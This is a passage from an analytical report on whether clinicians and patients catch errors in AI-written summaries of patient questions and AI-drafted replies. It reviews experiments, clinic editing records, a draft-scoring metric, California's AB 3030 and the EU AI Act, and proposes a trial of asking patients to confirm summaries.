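| Vedadi and colleagues | Notes and messages from simulated consultations | AMIE's own | 20 | Ratings before and after |
| Bedi and colleagues | Summaries of consultations and hospital stays | The model's own | 3 | GPT-5 counted omissions before and after |

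Choosing the faulty drafts in advance lets researchers count every miss, but it also means they decide how common and how obvious the errors are. In Biro and colleagues' set, 22% of the drafts were faulty, which may have kept the physicians unusually alert. Researchers may also pick errors that are harder or easier to spot than the usual ones. Using errors the model made on its own avoids both problems, but someone has to find them all first, and any error that person overlooks won't be counted as a miss.

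The setting also affects how carefully people read. In Sharma and colleagues' study, doctors worked with a visible timer that they could pause only for interruptions. Vedadi and colleagues told physicians to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome, but no patient's health depended on it. In Bedi and colleagues' study, clinicians spent more than 11 minutes on each document. These conditions differ from ordinary practice, where a doctor might have to answer 40 messages between appointments. Participants who know that researchers are studying their edits may check more carefully than usual, or less carefully because nobody can get hurt. The emergency department trial was more realistic in this respect because its doctors were signing documents for real families.

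Most of the samples are small, so the detection rates are rough, and they lead to very different estimates of how much review helps. Suppose again that 200 of every 1,000 question summaries are distorted. If clinicians corrected a third of them, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did with faulty drafts, 133 would get through. That number would be 36 at the emergency doctors' rate for unsupported additions and 145 at their rate for wrong abbreviations. These rates already include text the clinicians skimmed or didn't check, so they correspond to cd in the earlier model, the share of distorted summaries that a reviewer both compares and corrects.

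None of the experiments had a group in which the AI's text went out without review, so researchers can count the errors a clinician corrects but can't tell how much the corrections improve the patient's advice. Such a group could be unethical with real patients, but a simulation could include one safely.

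## What clinic records and rules show about review in practice

Clinic records show what clinicians do with AI text in actual practice. Most published records concern reply drafts and a few concern notes that AI tools write from recorded consultations, but none concern summaries of patients' questions.

### How often clinicians use reply drafts

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, all from the United States. Sixteen were simulations. The other seven took place in live health records, and all used Epic's drafting tool with GPT-4. Clinicians using this tool can choose "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply", and three of the live studies reported how often they chose the draft.

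The average rates of use were 12%, 17.5% and 20%. Hu and colleagues conclude that average use was no higher than 20%, but their table shows that the 17.5% rate rose to 35.8% at a later follow-up, after nurses had joined the study. In the same study, clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with minimal or no edits.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, covered 366 studies, 35 of them about AI reply drafts. They also found that the drafts were little used in live pilots and nearly always needed editing before they were sent. This is not independent confirmation, because several of the same researchers wrote both reviews and the reviews share many sources.

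Clinicians used AI drafts more often at a Dutch university hospital. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analysed 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the AI draft for 58% of the replies. All had completed an online course to get access, so they may have been keener than average.

Clinicians kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in only 43% of the replies that began with one. That is 227 replies, or 25% of all replies. They may have opened some of the other drafts by accident, or read them and decided to start again.

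In the Dutch study, clinicians who kept a good part of the draft took 53 seconds to start their reply and 74 seconds to write it, while those who chose a blank reply took 34 and 88 seconds. Clinicians who used the draft therefore spent about 19 seconds more on reading and 14 seconds less on writing, and the total times did not differ significantly. Nineteen seconds is enough to read a short draft once, but hardly enough to check it against the patient's record.

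A newer deployment study leaves the effect on speed unclear. The headline of *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) reports faster replies and no drop in after-hours work, but the article's description reports longer turnaround time.

### Why edits are a poor count of errors

Records of edits don't show how carefully a clinician reviewed a draft. A clinician could delete the greeting, add the clinic's phone number and leave a wrong dose in place, and the draft would be recorded as edited even though the error reached the patient. If another clinician read a correct draft carefully and sent it unchanged, the record would look the same as if they hadn't read it.

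Many edits do not correct errors. The eye doctors in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues often adapted a generic answer to local practice and to what their patients expected. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of what physicians changed in AI-written messages. Messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took more time overall. A hospital that counted all editing time as error correction would therefore overestimate the time spent correcting errors, mainly because it would include scheduling edits.

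Text similarity scores have the same weakness here as for summaries. Changing "can" to "cannot" in advice about warfarin might prevent a serious bleed, but rewriting a polite opening would lower the score more. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* similarly criticizes studies of AI-written consultation notes for relying on a single score for a whole note, which does not show what content the clinician changed.

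Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured how much of the draft text clinicians kept, but not how many errors the drafts contained or how many remained in the replies. They interpret their results as a sign of safe use, but the same figures could result either from careful review or from clinicians discarding drafts they disliked and trusting the rest.

Editing also varies greatly between clinicians. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports how physicians edited 960 consultation notes. They left 14.9% of the notes untouched and changed a median of 9% of the words. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects specialty, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed far more than family doctors. Personal habits probably explain much of the rest, because error rates would have to differ enormously to produce such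 a range.

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* measured review more directly, by surveying health professionals about how they check AI-written clinical documents. Users reported checking an average of 70% of the documents line by line, and 64% had come across a clinically relevant error. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely.

With the example figures from the earlier model of review, 88 distorted summaries per 1,000 would get through if reviewers compared 70% of summaries with the original questions. The true number could be higher, since people may overstate how carefully they check.

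To count the errors that review catches, researchers have to find the errors in the draft and then check whether they remain in the version the clinician sent, as they did in the children's emergency department trial.

### A score for the changes a clinician would make

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much clinicians would edit drafts, without having anyone edit them. They started with 146,000 primary care conversations from one American hospital system, each with a patient's message and a clinician's reply. They used 144,000 to train models and built three test sets, with 700 messages in total, from the remaining 2,000.

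The first set had 300 real messages with the replies that clinicians had sent. The second had another 300 real messages, with new replies written by paid clinicians who had more time. The third had 100 partly synthetic messages, also with new replies. Models then drafted replies to the messages, using a summary of the patient's record.

News accounts describe the work differently. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, an article from the researchers' university, calls it the first large-scale study of a portal that uses AI to draft physicians' replies. It mentions a physician replacing advice from "the portal's AI." Patient Care Online (2026) also describes the portal as using AI, and the title of JUCM's *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages* implies that clinicians rewrote drafts in practice.

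No clinician edited a draft in this study. Seegmiller and colleagues state that the hospital did not allow their models to draft replies to live messages. The study therefore can't show how often clinicians rewrite drafts or whether they catch errors in them.

To score a draft, a language model compares it with the clinician's reply, sentence by sentence. Let M be the amount of matching content, A the content the clinician would have to add, and D the content the clinician would have to delete. The score, edit-F1, combines two shares:

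precision = M / (M + D)

recall = M / (M + A)

edit-F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D)

If the draft has six sentences, the clinician's reply has four, and one sentence matches, the clinician would have to delete five sentences and add three. Precision is then 1/6, recall is 1/4, and edit-F1 is 2/10, or 0.20. The judging model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

| Draft, for the 100 partly synthetic messages | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
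|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models, basic prompt (average) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Three small models after the researchers' own training (average) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompt listing the themes of good replies | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician's reply (40 messages) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25% to 26% compared with deleting the whole draft and writing a new reply. In the example, deleting and rewriting takes ten changes and editing the draft takes eight, or 20% fewer. But a clinician starting with a blank reply would only have to write four sentences. If adding and deleting a sentence take equal effort, a draft saves effort over a blank reply only when more than half of it is worth keeping. The highest precision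 of any model in the table is 0.21, well below half.

Deleting is usually quicker than writing, so this comparison is too harsh on the drafts. Based on Gemini's averages, a clinician who wanted to send 100 words would find 43 of them in the draft, write the other 57 and delete about 172. The draft would save effort if deleting a word took less than about a quarter of the effort of writing one. But the clinician would also have to read all 215 words to decide what to delete. Dartmouth's warning that editing may take longer than writing is therefore plausible, but the study did not measure time.

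When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24, about the same as the best models. Clinicians would therefore rewrite most of a competent colleague's reply too. A low score can indicate an error, but it can also mean that two clinicians would say different things to the same patient.

### Drafts that answer when they should ask

Seegmiller and colleagues worked with 13 primary care physicians and nurses to identify eight themes in clinicians' replies: empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medication, medical assessment, medical planning, logistics, coordination of care, and advice on what to do if things change. A classifier then estimated how often each theme appeared. The figures for models are averages across the three small models.

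| Theme | Clinicians' replies | Models, basic prompt | Models after the researchers' own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |

With a basic prompt, most of the models' drafts assessed the patient's problem and proposed a plan, but few included questions about what a clinician would want to know first. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

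That draft might contain no false statements, so a reviewer looking for errors could let it through. To improve it, the reviewer has to think of a question the draft leaves out. This would be harder for someone working from a summary such as "Can reflux medication cause nausea?", which omits the patient's age and sex.

The researchers' own training method, TADPOLE, greatly reduced the gap. Models improve drafts theme by theme, and a model is then trained to prefer the better drafts to the worse ones. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 144,000 past conversations did not help, and the resulting models asked about symptoms in only 2% of drafts. One possible reason is that busy clinicians rarely ask such questions in writing, and the models learned to do the same. The 36% for clinicians is probably higher than the rate in everyday practice, because it includes replies by the paid clinicians, who had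 the list of themes.

Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, found similar problems in an older version of Epic's tool, which used GPT-3.5. Two primary care physicians read 201 draft replies to real patient messages at an academic medical centre in Ohio. They noted weaknesses in gathering information in 29.9% of the drafts and strengths in 21.4%. Some drafts asked questions that were out of place or that the patient had already answered. The physicians noted weaknesses in delivering information in 44.3% of the drafts and strengths in 21.4%.

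Among the 139 drafts that answered general messages rather than clerical requests, 56 had a weakness in delivering information. At least one physician thought that 34 of these failed to address what the patient wanted to know, while only 11 were wrong. A check of medical facts would therefore have missed the most common problem, the same one that a distorted summary of the patient's question would cause.

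The tool received little of the patient's record. For general messages, it was given the patient's preferred name, pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments, but not their medicines or test results. The physicians who assessed the drafts didn't have the rest of the record either, so they could have missed errors it would have revealed.

Six primary care physicians had tried the drafts before this assessment. Two left early for lack of enthusiasm, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool. They said reviewing and editing the drafts added to their mental effort, and existing features of the record system could do much the same job. Low use of drafts may therefore partly reflect a sensible judgement that they weren't worth checking.

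### When most drafts need no edits

In October 2026, Cao and colleagues published a comparison of radiation oncology drafts. Clinicians thought that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no edits, compared with about 70% of drafts from the hospital's own systems, which searched the patient's records before writing. Epic's drafts became less complete as the questions got harder, while the other drafts stayed about as complete.

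The 51 messages favoured the AI systems in one respect, because the researchers excluded questions that depended on attachments or earlier correspondence the models could not read. In a real inbox, a draft may be wrong because the model lacks such information.

The six clinicians also agreed less about correctness (average weighted kappa 0.25) than about any other quality with reported agreement, such as empathy (0.61). One clinician's view that a draft needs no edits is therefore weak evidence that it is correct. Cao and colleagues caution that less editing may not mean less work, because clinicians may still have to verify the facts and recommendations.

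If most drafts are good enough to send unchanged, editing rates are even less useful for monitoring review. The same would be true of correction rates for question summaries, because staff might correct very few either because the summaries are good or because nobody compares them with the messages.

### Why failures of review rarely come to light

No published incident report appears to describe a patient misled by an AI question summary or reply draft that a clinician had reviewed. The harmful examples in the research mostly come from tests, or from drafts that researchers assessed before anyone sent them. For instance, in a study of messages from teenage patients and the adults who write on their behalf, Hu and colleagues mention two drafts that revealed confidential information.

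The absence of reports is only weak evidence that review works, because a failure would look like an ordinary human mistake. Suppose a summary omits the age of a vomiting baby, and a doctor who relies on it sends advice meant for an adult. The parent sees the doctor's reply and no sign that an AI summary was involved. If the parent complains, an investigator finds the original message and the doctor's reply, and may conclude that the doctor misread the message.

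To trace an error to the summary, the clinic would have to keep the summary the doctor saw and a record of whether the doctor opened the full message. It would also have to keep the unedited version of any reply draft. A clinic that stores only the final reply can't tell whether the clinician introduced an error or failed to remove one from the draft.

Complaints, legal claims and staff reports also depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. Staff using Accurx can report a safety concern about a summary only if they have spotted the problem. A patient who gets generic advice may never learn that a detail in their message should have changed the advice.

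A clinic could look for these cases instead of waiting for reports. Doctors could check a random sample of conversations, and the clinic could also search for patients who soon wrote again to repeat their question or add "as I said in my first message". This search would find only some of the errors, and some patients would have repeated their question for other reasons, but it would not depend on staff recognising an AI mistake.

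### What the law asks of a reviewer

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must tell the patient that AI generated the message and explain how to contact a human. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message. The law doesn't cover purely administrative messages, such as those about appointments and bills.

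This exemption is defensible, because a clinician who reviews a message takes responsibility for it, and patients might soon ignore AI labels if every message carried one. But the law sets no standard for the review. It does not require the clinician to compare the reply with the patient's message, spend a minimum amount of time or record what they checked. A doctor who read only a distorted summary and then approved a fluent reply would appear to qualify.

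The exemption also makes failures harder to find, because clinics don't have to tell patients that AI was involved in a reviewed message. AB 3030 doesn't cover question summaries that only staff see, because they aren't communications to patients.

The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Under the same article, they should also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

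These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Many tools that summarise or answer patients' messages may not fall under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues state that their drafting tool is outside the EU's Medical Device Regulation because it has no medical purpose and does not support clinical decisions. To comply with that regulation, they told the model not to give medical advice, although many patients were asking for it. A tool that is not a medical device could still be high-risk if it sorts patients for emergency care, which the Act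 lists separately. An ordinary inbox summary probably would not be high-risk, even if staff use it to decide which message to open first.

Neither law requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. The AI Act comes closer, because it requires oversight to be effective and requires developers of high-risk systems to document an assessment of the oversight measures needed. A regulator could reasonably ask for test results under that wording. But the Act sets no minimum detection rate and does not require developers to test reviewers with known errors. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, it requires two people to confirm a match separately, but it doesn't specify how accurate they have to be.

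### What developers ask of a reviewer

Developers often set stricter conditions than the law does. Zhang and colleagues write that at least one medical practitioner must supervise the use of FaMeSumm, their method for training more faithful summarisers, and check every summary before a patient receives it. Checking whether a summary is faithful requires reading the source, so this condition covers the comparison between summary and source that AB 3030 leaves out.

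Zhang and colleagues' three doctors often disagreed, so if only one practitioner reviewed each summary, whether some summaries passed would depend on who was on duty. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a practitioner working at normal speed would find the errors that their doctors found.

Software can enforce part of such a condition. In the Dutch hospital, clinicians could not send a draft from the screen where it first appeared, but had to open it as a reply first. This adds a click but does not guarantee that anyone reads the text. Accurx relies on telling staff to read the full request.

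*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* recommends that institutions specify and monitor how staff check AI-written documents instead of assuming that they do. For question summaries, a clinic could require staff to open the original message before replying, and have a doctor regularly compare a sample of summaries and replies with the messages. Of the two, only the doctor's comparison would show how many errors get through, but none of the laws or developers' conditions described here requires it.

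## Whether patients can catch the errors themselves

Patients could check an AI summary of their own question before anyone acts on it. They know what they meant to ask, so they may notice if a concern has been left out. They have more trouble judging whether a medical claim is true or which missing detail would change the advice. Most experiments with patients and the public have tested these harder judgments, using AI answers, research summaries or simplified medical documents rather than summaries of patients' questions.

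### What the person who asked can recognise

The person with covid-19 who asked when they could return to work would probably reject a summary about the incubation period, and they wouldn't need medical training to do so. They also wouldn't have to reread a long message to check the summary, because they wrote it. Seeing a one-line version of their question may even remind a patient of something they forgot to mention, which a clinician couldn't find by comparing the two texts.

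But patients can also miss an omission because they know their own question so well. The parent of the vomiting eight-month-old might approve "What are the treatments for vomiting?" without noticing that the age is missing, because they read it with their own baby in mind. Patients might also notice an added diagnosis and still leave it in. The person with red sores knew they had not mentioned staphylococcus, but they might take the word for the system's medical opinion.

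Patients are probably good at noticing when a summary changes their request, but worse at noticing when it omits a fact they take for granted. No published experiment appears to have tested this with question summaries.

The nearest evidence from ordinary care comes from patients who read their doctors' notes. Bell and colleagues surveyed patients of three American health systems for a 2020 study in *JAMA Network Open*. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% reported a mistake, and 42% of those thought it was serious. The researchers did not check whether the patients were right or count the mistakes that patients missed. The survey suggests that patients can find errors in text about themselves, but it does not show what share they catch.

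### Why wrong medical claims get through

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the model's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

In the first experiment, 98 members of the public each read ten questions with answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They found the AI answers, including the low-accuracy ones, slightly easier to understand than the doctors'.

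Participants also had trouble recognising bad answers. In further tests, they found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them.

These errors can be hard for patients to catch. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drain. The model replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That reply addresses the question and sounds suitably cautious, so knowing the question does not help the reader reject it.

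Two features of the design limit the result. An answer counted as low accuracy even if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate, so some answers that people trusted may have been doubtful rather than wrong. Participants also read strangers' questions, so they could not check the answers against what they had meant to ask. The model is also old, and a newer one would probably give fewer bad answers, but that would not make the remaining ones easier to recognise.

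Shekar and colleagues also found that people trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. Patients may therefore be less likely to question an AI draft sent under their clinician's name.

Medical knowledge seems to help patients catch errors. *Understanding the concerns and choices of public when using large language models* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people who had used language models for health information. Those with medical knowledge were more likely to discover false statements. The interviewees had also learned to compare the models' answers with other sources. Someone without medical training can do this too, but a patient who trusts an answer has little reason to.

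People can also fail to benefit even when the model can produce the right answer. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) describes an experiment that Bean and colleagues, a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute, published in February 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults one medical scenario each, from a set of ten that ranged from a common cold to conditions needing urgent care, and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used the methods they would normally use at home.

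| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. Because the models mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, many participants must have seen a right answer without adopting it. Others gave the model too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the participant's first message contained only some of the relevant details.

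The study's participants were acting out a written scenario, and someone with real pain might describe it more fully. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that patients will know which missing details to add back to a summary.

### What plain-language summaries gain and lose

Other studies have tested whether AI can help patients understand medical text. The AI in these studies summarises research or a medical record, not the patient's question. They are still useful here because they compare readers' opinions of a text with its accuracy or how well they understood it.

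In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people without medical training. Each read three expert-written plain-language summaries of medical research reviews. For three other reviews, each participant asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a personalised summary based on the conversation. Comprehension scores averaged 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% interval 0.21 to 1.39). Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries and 13 did worse, most of them by a single point.

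Personalising the summary may not explain the whole gain. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could have helped them with the later ones, and they could also have learned from talking with the chatbot. The two kinds of summary also differed in length and style.

Participants rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, including how faithful they seemed to the research (4.28 out of 5, compared with 4.05). But people who gave higher ratings did not understand more. The correlation between ratings and comprehension was at most 0.08 in either direction.

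To measure accuracy, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without a profile of the reader, then had GPT-5.2 judge them. The table gives the scores for GPT-5.2's own summaries, as percentages.

| Information about the reader | Claims supported by the source | Added explanations supported by medical literature | Reader's questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 64.2 | 42.5 |
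| Profile as a list of facts | 95.2 | 50.9 | 56.4 |
| Profile as a first-person story | 92.3 | 48.8 | 55.7 |

Giving the model the profile as a list helped it cover more of the reader's questions but doubled the share of unsupported claims, from 2.4% to 4.8%. Both accuracy scores also fell for the other four models with either kind of profile. The very low scores for added explanations may understate their accuracy, because the judge checked each explanation against only five short extracts from medical papers and could fail a true one that none of the extracts mentioned. This doesn't explain why scores fell when the models received a profile, unless the personalised explanations covered more obscure points.

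The study shows that a patient's good opinion of a summary is poor evidence that they have understood it. It does not show that readers rated false sentences highly, because the summaries the models wrote for this test were not the ones participants had rated. Readers would probably find it easier to notice which of their questions went unanswered, and even the best version covered only 56% of their questions.

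*No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) describes how researchers in Croatia randomly gave 133 patients with breast cancer either ChatGPT summaries or the original ones written by experts. Comprehension, trust and clarity were about the same in both groups. The researchers did not test whether patients would notice an error, and they recommend combining AI summaries with expert review.

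Some studies asked only for opinions. In *A quality improvement project of patient perception of AI-generated discharge summaries* (Bass, Bodimeade and Choudhury, 2025), 47 parents of children having their tonsils removed compared two letters written by ChatGPT with two written by doctors. The parents rated the medical information in the AI letters as significantly better. But the AI letters described hypothetical patients, so the parents could not know whether a detail was wrong.

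The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that AI replies rated as more empathetic were sometimes less consistent with the scientific consensus and potentially more harmful.

### Summaries before a consultation

*Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, November 2026) reported that patients who received plain-language AI summaries before seeing a neurosurgeon said they had better interactions. *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (Redacción Médica, 2026) describes a modest gain in satisfaction and shorter consultations in what appears to be the same German trial, which did not study effects on health.

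The trial appears to be AI-INFOCARE, which Hasani, Richter and colleagues planned at a university hospital in Dresden and described in *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (2025). Their protocol called for 300 outpatients. A system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 would rewrite each patient's referral letter or test findings in simple German, and half the patients would receive the result at check-in. The system would not summarise the patients' own questions.

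A member of the study team, usually a physician or medically trained researcher, had to check every summary against the original document before the patient saw it. The 12-item checklist covered problems such as invented content and missing warnings. Patients could write down questions for the doctor, but the protocol has no step for them to correct the summary. Some could have made useful corrections. For example, a patient would know if the referral letter named the wrong leg.

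The main outcome was how patients rated their interaction with the doctor. The researchers also planned to record how long the consultation took and how well patients felt they understood it. The study treated accuracy as a safety check. Reviewers logged their corrections, and doctors could report misunderstandings caused by a summary. Better communication would therefore not show that patients can find errors, particularly since staff had already removed the errors they noticed.

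The control group received no plain-language text, so a good summary written by a person might have worked equally well. One of the researchers is affiliated with Simply Onno, the company that supplied the AI system.

A trial at the Technical University of Munich shows why simplified medical reports need to be checked. A model simplified CT reports for people with cancer. The simplified reports took less effort to read, but the model introduced clinically relevant errors, according to The ASCO Post. A patient who could not understand the original report could hardly have used it to find the errors.

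### When the reader is the only reviewer

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, summarise web pages rather than the patient's question, and no clinician checks each one before the reader sees it. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that some of them gave misleading health advice, including one that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because patients who can't keep their weight up may become too weak for treatment. Few readers would question this advice, because healthy people are so often told to eat less fat.

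Another Overview listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex. Readers may not know that these affect which results are normal, so someone with liver disease could wrongly conclude that their test was normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, but that from what it could see, the Overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. It said most Overviews were accurate. After removing the Overviews for some searches about liver tests, Google declined to comment on individual removals but said its clinicians had found that much of the disputed information was not inaccurate.

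A list of normal ranges can mislead readers to whom the ranges don't apply, even if every number is correct, and the links help only readers who open them. The objection about screenshots is still fair, and a handful of examples can't show how often Overviews mislead people.

### Asking the patient to confirm the question

A patient who confirms a summary of their question is checking whether the system has understood them. Doctors invite a similar check when they summarise a patient's story aloud and ask whether they have missed anything. In a related technique called teach-back, clinicians check the patient's understanding by asking them to explain in their own words what they have just heard.

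Vanderbilt's assistant lets patients edit or discard its version of their message. However, no published trial appears to have counted how many errors patients catch when an AI system shows them a summary of their question. Studies of satisfaction or teach-back don't measure this.

A trial could recruit people sending real questions to a clinic and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would send the message without seeing the summary. The second would see the summary and answer "Is this what you want to ask?" The third would also see a list of details the summary left out, and could restore any that mattered. The list might help the parent of the vomiting baby, who would see "8 months old" among the missing details. But patients might restore everything, which would make the summary as long as the message.

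Researchers would identify the errors independently by interviewing patients about what they had wanted to know and having several doctors decide which missing details could change the advice. They would report separate detection rates for lost requests and missing medical details. The trial should also count how many good summaries patients make worse and how many people give up before sending their question. Staff would have to read every original message in full so that nobody's care depended on an experimental summary.

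Suppose patients asked the simple question fixed 40% of distorted summaries and patients given the list fixed 60%. To detect that difference reliably, a trial would need about 100 distorted summaries in each of those two groups. It would need about 500 patients per group if a fifth of summaries are distorted, or 2,000 if a twentieth are.

Confirmation by patients could also lead clinicians to stop comparing summaries with the original messages. In the earlier example, clinicians corrected a third of 200 distorted summaries and let 133 through. If patients first fixed half of the 200 and clinicians still corrected a third of the rest, 67 would get through. If clinicians stopped comparing, the number would rise to 100. That is still fewer than 133, but many of the errors that patients missed could be medical details whose importance only a clinician would recognise.
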